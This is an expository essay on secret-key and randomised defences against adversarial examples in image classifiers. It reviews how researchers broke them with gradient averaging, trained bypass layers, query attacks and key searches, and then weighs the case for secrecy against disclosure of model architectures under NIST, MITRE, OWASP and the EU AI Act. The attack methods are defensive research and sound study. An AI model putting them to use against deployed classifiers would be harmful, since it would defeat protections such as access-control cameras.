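Under three versions of a strong gradient attack, ordinary networks misclassified practically every digit, while the keyed ones misclassified only 9% to 15%. A simpler attack caused an error rate of 92% without the key and 18% with it. The key also raised the error rate on unaltered digits from 1% to between 1.4% and 3%. The adversarial examples apparently came from the same networks without the shuffling, so the test mainly shows that attacks on an ordinary network transfer poorly to a shuffled one.

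A key helps against adversarial examples only if it changes which inputs the network gets wrong. A secret rotation can protect stored face templates, but it would not help against adversarial examples, because the system would accept the same ones with or without it.

### Scrambling a picture block by block

Shuffling a whole photograph destroys most of the patterns that a network relies on. AprilPyone and Kiya, two researchers in Tokyo, tried it on CIFAR-10 and got an accuracy of 65%, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet they got 10%. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, therefore shuffle only within small blocks, which preserves the rough layout of the picture. With blocks of 4×4 pixels, a CIFAR-10 picture goes through these steps:

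1. The software cuts the picture, which measures 32×32 pixels, into 64 blocks.
2. It writes each block as a list *b* of 48 numbers, since each of the 16 pixels has three colour values.
3. The key sets a random order *v* of the positions 1 to 48, and the software rearranges every list in that order, so that $b'(k) = b(v_k)$.
4. It turns the lists back into blocks, returns each block to its place and passes the scrambled picture to the network.

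If the list had only four numbers, (10, 200, 30, 90), the order (3, 1, 4, 2) would turn it into (30, 10, 90, 200). The owner uses the same key for every block of every picture, in training and afterwards.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for different block sizes. The attacker knows the algorithm and the network's weights but has to guess the key, and may change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. The key size is the logarithm of the number of possible orderings.

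| Block size | Key size | Accuracy without attack | Success of a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scrambling | – | 95.5% | 100% |
| 2×2 | 29 bits | 94.5% | 9.8% |
| 4×4 | 203 bits | 91.8% | 3.3% |
| 8×8 | about 1,180 bits | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| 16×16 | about 6,260 bits | 76.2% | 3.4% |

Lengthening the key from 203 bits to 6,260 lowered accuracy by more than 15 points and did not make the attack any less successful. A key can also be too short. The values in a 2×2 block can be ordered in only 479 million ways, and someone who had the weights could probably try them all and find the one that made the network accurate. The designers recommend 4×4 blocks. On ImageNet, these lowered accuracy from 73.7% to 72.4%, and the gradient attack succeeded 5.7% of the time.

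AprilPyone and Kiya also tested a variant that inverts half the brightness values in each block. The key decides which half, so there are about 32 trillion possible keys (45 bits). An attacker who had the model's weights started from a random guess at the key, swapped two positions at a time, and kept each swap that made the network more accurate. After at most about 11,000 trials, 78% of attacks using the guessed key succeeded. Shannon had warned against keys like this one, which an opponent can solve bit by bit. With the same search, only 3.7% of attacks succeeded against block shuffling.

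### Attacks that do not need the key

AprilPyone and Kiya had also tried query attacks, which seemed to fail. The random-pattern attack that Uesato and colleagues had used on other defences succeeded only 3% of the time against 4×4 blocks. In this test, though, the attacker had to scramble each query with their own, incorrect key. That setup may suit a service whose customers each hold a key, but a system that serves strangers, like the camera at an office door, has to apply the correct key to each query itself.

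Later that year the same researchers tested this second arrangement in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020). They report that three query attacks, including the random-pattern one, succeeded against their own scheme between 98.9% and 99.9% of the time. Success rates were almost the same against the full shuffle of Taran and colleagues. One attack used only 2,000 queries per picture. The owner's software scrambled every query correctly, so the attacker could measure how the scores changed without knowing anything about the key.

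The proposed remedy was to train nine models with different keys and let them vote on the label. The attacks then succeeded at most 9% of the time. However, the attacker saw scores from only one of the nine models, and so was trying to fool a model that had only one vote. An attacker who used a label-only attack would not be misled in this way.

An attacker who has the weights can get round the key without sending any queries. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, did this by training a substitute for the secret step. They kept the owner's network *f* fixed, put a new trainable layer *h* in front of it, and adjusted *h* until the combination labelled ordinary training pictures correctly:

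$$\min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L\big(f(h(x)),\,y\big)\big],$$

where *L* measures how wrong the answer is for picture *x* with the correct label *y*. The layer *h* does not have to reproduce the key. It only has to turn a normal picture into something the network can read, and the attacker can then follow the gradient through the whole combination. The resulting examples reduced the accuracy of a block-shuffling classifier on CIFAR-10 from 96.98% to 0%.

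Taran and colleagues foresaw a bypass of this kind but thought it impossible because the attacker could never see the transformed pictures needed to train it. The bypass layer instead learns from the correct labels, which the training data provides. An owner can prevent the attack by also hiding the weights, but then the key is no longer the only secret, and the weights are harder to replace than a key.

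Rusu and colleagues also designed a more robust keyed defence of their own. For each picture, it trains a tiny network to output the colour at every position, starting from random values determined by a secret 64-bit number. The classifier then reads that network's internal values instead of the pixels. Accuracy fell from 93% to 35% under the bypass attack, and to 37% under attacks transferred from 23 other models. The researchers don't claim that the classifier itself is robust, and an ordinary gradient attack fooled it every time when the bypass layer replaced the secret step. The defence also takes as much computation as running a large image network.

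### Why such a key is weaker than a cipher's

Standard ciphers have survived decades of expert attacks, though nobody has proved them unbreakable, and the security of some cryptographic methods depends on mathematical problems that many people have tried to solve. Keyed classifiers have no such support. Rusu and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Garg and others that a classifier could be secure in the cryptographer's sense, with adversarial examples that exist but take too long to find. In 2022 they still considered building one for images an open problem, and that appears to be largely unchanged in 2026. The later schemes also rest on experiments alone. Most of the favourable results come from Kiya's research group, and Rusu and colleagues broke that group's scheme in an independent test.

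A wrong key also degrades the output much less than it would in a cipher. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys on their own defence. Accuracy averaged about 30%, three times the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, and reached 57% with the best wrong key.

Adversarial examples may therefore transfer from one key to another. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) started from a public vision transformer and trained keyed versions of it in two ways. Full training adjusts all the weights, while LoRA, which needs less computation, leaves them fixed and trains additional weights that make up less than 2% of the total. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet when an attacker may change each colour value by at most 4 of 255 levels.

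| Training | Block size | No attack | Examples from the public model | Examples from a model with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4×4 | 83.4% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Full | 16×16 | 82.0% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| LoRA | 4×4 | 81.1% | 78.4% | 51.6% |
| LoRA | 8×8 | 79.9% | 78.7% | 7.6% |
| LoRA | 16×16 | 79.7% | 79.0% | 0.7% |

The attacker with a guessed key did very well against the LoRA models, but against the fully trained models it did worse than an attacker with no key. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA's few added weights do not fully capture the scrambling, but they had not yet found the cause. All keys of one size are equally long, so an owner could not have told from the key that the LoRA models were unsafe.

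The fully trained models provide the best argument for keys. If every door camera has its own key, an intruder who buys the same camera and takes it apart learns only that camera's key, and attacks prepared on it should mostly fail on other cameras. But each key, including a replacement for a leaked one, needs its own training run, which took 15 hours on four graphics processors. For face recognition, each camera would also need its own set of templates.

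### Why random choices alone failed

Some defences make a random choice for every picture and hide only the outcome. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2018), Xie and colleagues enlarged each picture to a random size and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. If a 299-pixel picture can grow to any size from 299 to 330 pixels and go anywhere in a 331-pixel frame, there are 12,528 combinations, or 13.6 bits. The system picks a new one each time, so an attacker can't predict which one the next picture will get.

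Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that the attacker doesn't have to. The attacker looks for a change that works on average over all the choices, and follows the average of the gradients for a sample of them:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(t_r(x)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_{r_i}(x)),y\big),$$

where $t_r$ is the resizing and padding under random choice *r*. This is the attack that left random resizing and padding with 1% accuracy in the tests by Uesato and colleagues.

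Averaging the gradient works because one network has to recognise the picture under every combination, so its weaknesses are largely the same under all of them. A keyed network only has to work with one key, and when AprilPyone and Kiya averaged the gradient over 30 guessed keys, the attack on block shuffling succeeded 1.7% of the time.

### Choosing at random among keyed models

Secret keys had failed against query attacks, and random choices had failed against attackers who could average over them. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) combined the two in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They trained four vision transformers with different keys. For each query, the system averaged the outputs of three or four of them, chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The gradient attacker had no access to the keys, and the query attacker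 could see the system's scores.

| System | No attack | Gradient attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 99.0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| One keyed model | 97.7% | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| Four keyed models, all used | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Four keyed models, three or four at random | 98.2% | 98.2% | 76.5% |

The third row shows that having several keys doesn't protect against queries when the attacker sees the combined answer. The random choice provided the protection, because the query attack keeps each small change that seems to improve the score, and the attacker can't tell whether the change or a different random choice improved it. With a fifth model, accuracy under the query attack rose to 80%. On ImageNet, with smaller permitted changes, accuracy under attack was 67% with a random choice among four models, compared with 7% when all four contributed every time.

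The ensemble also limits the damage from a leaked key. Accuracy under the gradient attack was still 96% when the attacker had one of the four keys, but fell to 28% with two and to 0.3% with all four.

Iijima and colleagues did not test an attacker who sends each picture several times and averages the scores. There are only five ways to choose three or four models out of four, so perhaps twenty repetitions would remove most of the randomness. Sending twenty times as many queries might get the attacker noticed but would probably not stop them. Averaging also defeated random resizing, so the 76.5% should count as an upper limit.

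The researchers compare their ensemble with the best public defences of the time. Under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, the ensemble kept 76% accuracy and the leading public model kept 71%. On unaltered pictures, the ensemble was right 98% of the time and the public model 93%. But the public model was tested against an attacker who knew everything about it. The comparison is not fair because only keyed models have a secret, as MaungMaung and colleagues acknowledge about their own models.

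### What is it worth to hide that a model has a defence?

An owner who can't keep a design secret might still hide which kind of model is in use. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied the smallest such secret, which is whether a model has any defence against adversarial examples. They ran nine attacks across 181 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The attacker makes examples on a surrogate model, never queries the target, and has one attempt per picture.

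The attacks usually worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table shows how often the target mislabelled ImageNet pictures under one attack, VNI-FGSM.

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

This is a zero-sum game, because the attacker wants the number as high as possible and the owner wants it as low as possible. If the owner announces an undefended model, the attacker picks an undefended surrogate and gets 58.16%. If the owner announces a defended model, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and gets 36.41%. An owner who has to announce the choice will therefore use a defended model.

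An owner who hides the choice can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model. Suppose this happens with probability *q*. The attacker then gets

$$58.16\,q + 30.01\,(1-q) = 30.01 + 28.15\,q$$

with an undefended surrogate, and

$$34.84\,q + 36.41\,(1-q) = 36.41 - 1.57\,q$$

with a defended one. The attacker will use whichever is higher. The first expression rises with *q* and the second falls, so the owner does best where they are equal, at *q* = 6.40/29.72 = 0.2153. Both then come to 36.07%. By the same reasoning, the attacker should use an undefended surrogate about 5% of the time, which guarantees the attacker 36.07% on average whatever the owner does.

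Hiding the choice therefore gains the defender 0.34 percentage points. The gain is small because an attacker who knows nothing about the target should already use a defended surrogate 95% of the time, and learning that the target is defended only raises that to 100%.

Even this small benefit depends partly on which errors are counted. The figures include pictures that the models mislabel without any attack, which is 24.22% for the undefended models and 28.34% for the defended ones. After subtracting these, the defended surrogate adds 10.62 points of error to undefended targets and 8.07 to defended ones. A defended model is then the better choice against either surrogate, and hiding the choice has no benefit. Counting every mistake is reasonable, since all of them affect the owner, but undefended models are then useful in the mixture because they are more accurate on ordinary pictures.

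The owner lost at most 1.04 points by announcing the choice in any of the 18 combinations of attack and image dataset, and lost nothing in seven of them. VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10 is one of the seven, because defended models did better there whichever surrogate the attacker used. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Their measurements support this, but another of their results matters more to model owners. Earlier studies had tested transfer attacks using only undefended surrogates. Under that restriction, the best attack raised the error rate of defended models on CIFAR-10 by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 17.2 when defended surrogates were also allowed. An owner who relied on the earlier tests would have overestimated the defence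 by far more than secrecy could make up for.

The study also excludes query attacks because owners can limit the number of queries, although the attack by Liu and colleagues needs very few.

### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

The open owner in this game must announce a definite choice, either defended or undefended, while the secretive owner may choose between them at random. The comparison therefore changes both openness and the ability to randomise, and the difference of 0.34 points comes from losing that ability, not from openness.

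Suppose the owner publishes the whole policy, including the 21.53% probability that each picture goes to an undefended model, and hides only the outcome of each draw. The attacker can then calculate the result of both options in advance, but both give 36.07%, so publishing the policy leaves the owner no worse off.

This holds for every zero-sum game with a finite number of options. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

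$$\min_{q}\max_{p}\ p^{\top}A\,q \;=\; \max_{p}\min_{q}\ p^{\top}A\,q,$$

where *A* is the table of results and *p* and *q* are the probabilities with which the attacker and the owner choose their options. On the left, the owner commits to *q* first and the attacker responds with full knowledge of it. On the right, the attacker has to commit first. Since the two sides are equal, an owner who has chosen the best probabilities gains nothing by hiding them. Kerckhoffs's principle recommends the same division, with the probabilities as the public design and the draw as the key.

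But the draw is a very short key, since a choice between two models with these odds holds about 0.75 bits. If the owner draws once and keeps the chosen model, an attacker who can send queries will soon find out which it is. For example, of 20 pictures altered using an undefended surrogate, an undefended target would mislabel about 12 and a defended one about 6. The owner therefore has to draw again for every picture. The system will then sometimes give different answers for the same photograph, and an attacker allowed several attempts can keep trying until a draw is favourable.

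Choosing at random should help more when the owner has better options than leaving a model undefended. Fenaux and colleagues suggest combining defences between which adversarial examples do not transfer. Fully trained models with different keys come close to meeting this condition, and an owner could publish everything about such a system except the keys and the random choices.

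## What should developers disclose, and what may they withhold?

Developers can reasonably keep an architecture from the public if they let independent experts examine it and test the model against attackers who know the whole design. They have much less reason to hide how well the model resists attacks, because customers need to know this to decide how far to trust it. Much of the disagreement is about whether outsiders would find flaws in time for anyone to fix them, and whether secrecy protects users or only the company's profits.

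### The case for openness

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) draws lessons for AI developers from the history of computer security. According to the paper, hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attack harder, because the attacker first has to find out how the system works. But secrecy also gives developers a false sense of security and keeps away people who would find their mistakes. An attacker can still find a flaw that nobody has published.

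HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, is a recent example of a public design whose flaw was found before anyone deployed it. The design was public because HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an AI model working with one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). If the design had been secret, HAWK might have been deployed with the flaw.

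Machine learning research has benefited from openness too. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) mentions DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. Its published evaluation was flawed, and other researchers found some of the flaws because they could read the code.

Openness can also help people who will never read a design. Someone whose bank or welfare office uses a model usually can't judge it and often can't refuse to deal with it. They have to rely on researchers, standards bodies and regulators, who can't judge it well without knowing how it works. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* adds that companies have little commercial reason to disclose this information, because few customers ask for it.

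This argument depends on two conditions that many models don't meet. First, somebody has to examine the design. A candidate for a national standard attracts experts, but a small company's door camera probably doesn't. Second, somebody has to be able to fix what the experts find. HAWK's designers could withdraw it, but nobody knows how to remove all adversarial examples from an image classifier. The same paper mentions a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because vulnerabilities in biosecurity are also hard to fix.

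### The case for withholding

Supporters of secrecy point out that most real attackers are not experts in machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The attackers mostly used simple tricks that don't require a gradient, such as restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) or cropping it (20).

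Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook fights spam. Its system looks first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally at the content of a post. Spammers typically can't tell which check blocked them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Someone who knew the content classifier's architecture would still have to get past the other checks.

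In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies do not immediately need a model that resists adversarial examples. They consider attacks with full knowledge of a model impractical in most cases, because anyone with that much access usually has an easier option. An intruder who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record instead of the scan. They regard attacks with partial knowledge as realistic, but cite an experiment in which these succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

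They also work out when a robust model is worth having. Making a model robust usually costs some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If only a share *s* succeeds, perhaps because the design is secret, the robust model is worth having when

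$$z < \frac{c_a\,p\,\big(s-(1-A)\big)}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}.$$

This leaves out the extra cost of training. The table shows the largest acceptable loss of accuracy for a model that is 95% accurate, if 1% of inputs are attacks.

| Cost of a successful attack | Every attack succeeds | A third of attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary mistake | 0.95 points | 0.28 points |
| 100 times an ordinary mistake | 48 points | 14 points |

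In the first row, secrecy makes a robust model even harder to justify. In the second row, the owner should give up as much as 14 points of accuracy for robustness even if secrecy stops two thirds of attacks. At an office door, letting in an intruder could easily do 100 times as much harm as briefly locking out an employee. But attacks on a door are rare, and if only one attempt in 10,000 is an attack, the acceptable accuracy losses in the second row fall to about 0.94 and 0.28 points.

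Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also accept that robust methods were one of the few options for Cylance, whose customers could take its product apart.

### How each side can answer the other

The phishing study is weaker evidence than it looks. Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages the detector was unsure about, so their sample excludes pages that fooled it completely, which may include the most skilful attacks. They also acknowledge that they can't prove how an attacker made a particular page.

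Attackers can also succeed without knowing the design. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors without looking any different. Contestants could see the detectors' scores but not how the detectors worked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

| Place | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | two people, finished on day 42 |
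| 2nd | 343 | finished on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | one person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | probably automated |

The third-place contestant needed less than two weeks, so hiding the design gave little protection against someone who knew web pages well. The competition doesn't show how much faster they would have been if they had known the design.

Stopping unskilled attackers is also a poor reason to hide an architecture, because someone who blurs a logo wouldn't know what to do with a list of layers. The most capable attackers can often recover the design or manage without it. Secrecy mainly helps against people in between, who could use a published design but can't recover it themselves or don't think it's worth the effort. AI agents that reverse-engineer products are probably making this group smaller.

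Supporters of secrecy have a good argument when the hidden information is a rule or a score. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* concedes that people will game any measure once they know that important decisions depend on it. If a spam filter's owner publishes the words that count against an email, spammers will avoid them. The paper says there is no known good parallel in computer security, but that disclosing such measures still has benefits, partly because outsiders need them to check a model for bias. Architecture is different because a spammer can't learn which words to avoid from the number of layers.

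One reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper thought it reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. A hidden step that merely confuses the usual attack may stop working once attackers learn about it, whereas a limit of five attempts at an office door would still work. The researchers replied that reviewers shouldn't reject a defence just because it assumes an attacker with limited knowledge, if such attackers are likely in practice. This is a fair point about research, but it doesn't address the reviewer's objection to defences that depend on secrecy.

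### Security, profit and misuse

Companies may withhold an architecture mainly to protect the model from attack, prevent competitors from copying it, or make it harder for others to build something dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models as reasons for leaving out the model's architecture and size. It did not say how much each reason counted. OpenAI also said it planned to give further details to outside parties who could advise it on what to publish.

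Companies have different reasons for withholding a model's architecture, and each calls for a different response. If a company is protecting a trade secret, it can show the design to a regulator who is bound to keep it confidential. If it is protecting the model from attack, it can measure how much harder attacks become when the attacker doesn't know the design. If it is worried about misuse, it has to consider what a malicious group could do with the architecture alone. Such a group would still need training data, computing power and people who know how to use them. It could do without most of these if it stole the weights, so companies have a much stronger reason to protect the weights than the architecture.

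In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and described their design. The larger has about 117 billion weights in 36 layers. OpenAI therefore doesn't treat every architecture as dangerous, which suggests that competition is an important reason for its silence about its best models. But those models may also use methods that OpenAI considers riskier to share.

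In 2026, the leading developers still differ in what they disclose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish long reports on what their best models can do and how they behaved in safety tests, but generally not the number of layers, the size of each layer or the total number of weights. Developers of open-weight models have to reveal the architecture, because nobody could run the weights without it. Many of them say much less about their training data, which can make their models hard for outsiders to examine properly even though the architecture is public.

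*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* doubts that openness would damage the industry. Companies raised the same objection to disclosure in computer security, but disclosure has increased there without apparently crippling anyone. However, the most successful examples are components such as encryption algorithms, and many companies use these public algorithms in products whose overall design is secret. This history supports publishing a defence so that experts can test it, but provides less evidence on whether a company should publish its whole model.

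The paper compares the misuse of AI with that of encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor. Criminals use these tools, but security researchers have mostly defended their development because the tools also protect dissidents and journalists. The comparison is limited because, as the paper notes, some people fear that widely available AI could threaten humanity's existence, a fear with no equivalent in computer security.

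### What guidance and laws require

The American standards agency NIST treats knowledge of a model's design mainly as a matter of testing. Its voluntary guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes attackers with no knowledge of the system as the most realistic. It says the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge is to find out how a system holds up in the worst case. It doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on what the system is for.

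MITRE, which catalogues attacks and defences, advises secrecy. Its guidance, as copied in *mitre atlas course of action* by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, recommends that organisations limit what they publish about the machine learning in their products. It also says they should consider withholding researchers' names, department structures and even locations, since outsiders might infer technical details from them.

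MITRE's reason is that many companies train a public architecture on their own data, so an attacker who learns which architecture a company used can build a more realistic surrogate. But it rates searching technical publications for such information as "demonstrated" rather than "realized", its label for techniques that real attackers have used. Hiding researchers' names would also make it harder to recruit them and harder for outsiders to report flaws. For most companies, these drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefit of making a surrogate slightly worse.

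OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, warns that many attacks become "dramatically easier" when an attacker can access a model's attributes. It therefore recommends protecting the model from theft, unless it is already public. It also recommends limiting who can access the model and how much detail its output contains, unless the attacker can use the same model or a similar one instead. These are large exceptions, because many products start from popular public weights.

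Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws in AI systems, goes furthest. Its *Layers Disclosure* treats the layers of a network as a security boundary, so revealing them counts as a flaw. 0DIN argues that attackers who know how the layers are arranged can copy the model more easily, find its weaknesses and tailor their attacks. In its example, an attacker queries a language model, works out how many blocks it has, and builds a close replica.

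The harm in that example is mainly commercial, since the company loses its lead over competitors. The attack in the example also recovers more than the published attacks on large language models, which recovered the hidden dimension and the final layer. Even with a complete list of layers, a competitor could not build a close replica without weights that work as well. Still, it makes sense for a company to accept such reports, because whatever reveals the layers may also reveal something more sensitive, and the company can close the leak before others find it.

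The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to share their models' architectures, but not to publish them. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| Recipient | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | technical documentation, including the architecture, the number of weights and the training process |
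| Companies that build products on the model | shorter documentation, also including the architecture and the number of weights |
| The public | a summary of the content used for training |

The Act lets developers protect trade secrets in what they give to other companies. Authorities must keep confidential information secret, ask only for what they strictly need and secure the files they hold. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to prepare the first two documents if they publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. This exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

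The Act therefore treats the architecture as something authorities and business customers need to know but the public doesn't. This fits the evidence on security fairly well. However, if every company that builds on a popular model knows its architecture, the developer shouldn't count on secrecy to stop an attack.

### Testing a model as if its design were known

A developer can keep a design from the public and still test the model as if everyone knew it. The company that makes the camera for the office door might divide its information like this:

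| Information | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Purpose, error rates, test results, and the kinds of attack the camera does not withstand | everyone |
| Architecture, input size, weights and defences | independent testers, and regulators who need them |
| Templates, keys and passwords | only the staff and systems that need them |

The company can let testers work on its premises so that the weights never leave. It should describe the attacks that the camera doesn't withstand in enough detail for a customer to respond, for example by posting a guard, but it doesn't have to publish a working mask pattern. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* considers statements about what a system doesn't withstand as important as promises about what it can do, and finds that AI developers have paid less attention to them.

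The testers should know every defence and design attacks to get round it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend such adaptive attacks because stronger attacks have often broken published defences that had withstood only weak ones. In tests by Uesato and colleagues, for example, only adversarial training remained effective against attacks chosen to suit each defence.

Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training one of the three most promising approaches. The others are randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model behaves correctly within certain limits. None of the three relies on hiding the design, but the first two reduce accuracy and formal verification takes a lot of computation.

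Private cooperation between a developer and outside researchers can also work. After Carlini and colleagues measured the hidden dimensions of OpenAI's models with the company's permission, OpenAI changed its interface, and the public learned about the weakness but not every secret it had exposed. In a more modest example, Facebook described its four checks in a way that gave researchers a realistic picture of a spam filter without giving spammers its rules.

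Testing a defence with full knowledge of its design doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Quiring and colleagues' median filter held up in such tests, but Gao and colleagues later bypassed it with a kind of attack that the first team had not tried. Knowing the design helps testers only if they also think of the right attack, which is a good reason to involve more than one team.

Another weakness of confidential testing is that the company can influence what testers look at and what they may publish. According to *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, some companies have told AI researchers to remove parts of their findings, and the terms of many AI services discourage or forbid the work needed to find flaws. Even some programmes that invite reports of flaws have restrictive terms. There is little public evidence on how often confidential reviews of a model's architecture find serious problems,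 because the results usually stay confidential too.

Companies could make such tests more useful by publishing two success rates, one for attackers who know everything and one for attackers who have to guess the design. In FACESEC's main test, stickers nearly always worked when the attacker had full knowledge of the system and hardly ever when the attacker had none. A customer who saw only the second rate would think the system almost immune to stickers, but one who saw both would know how much of that protection could disappear if the design and weights leaked.
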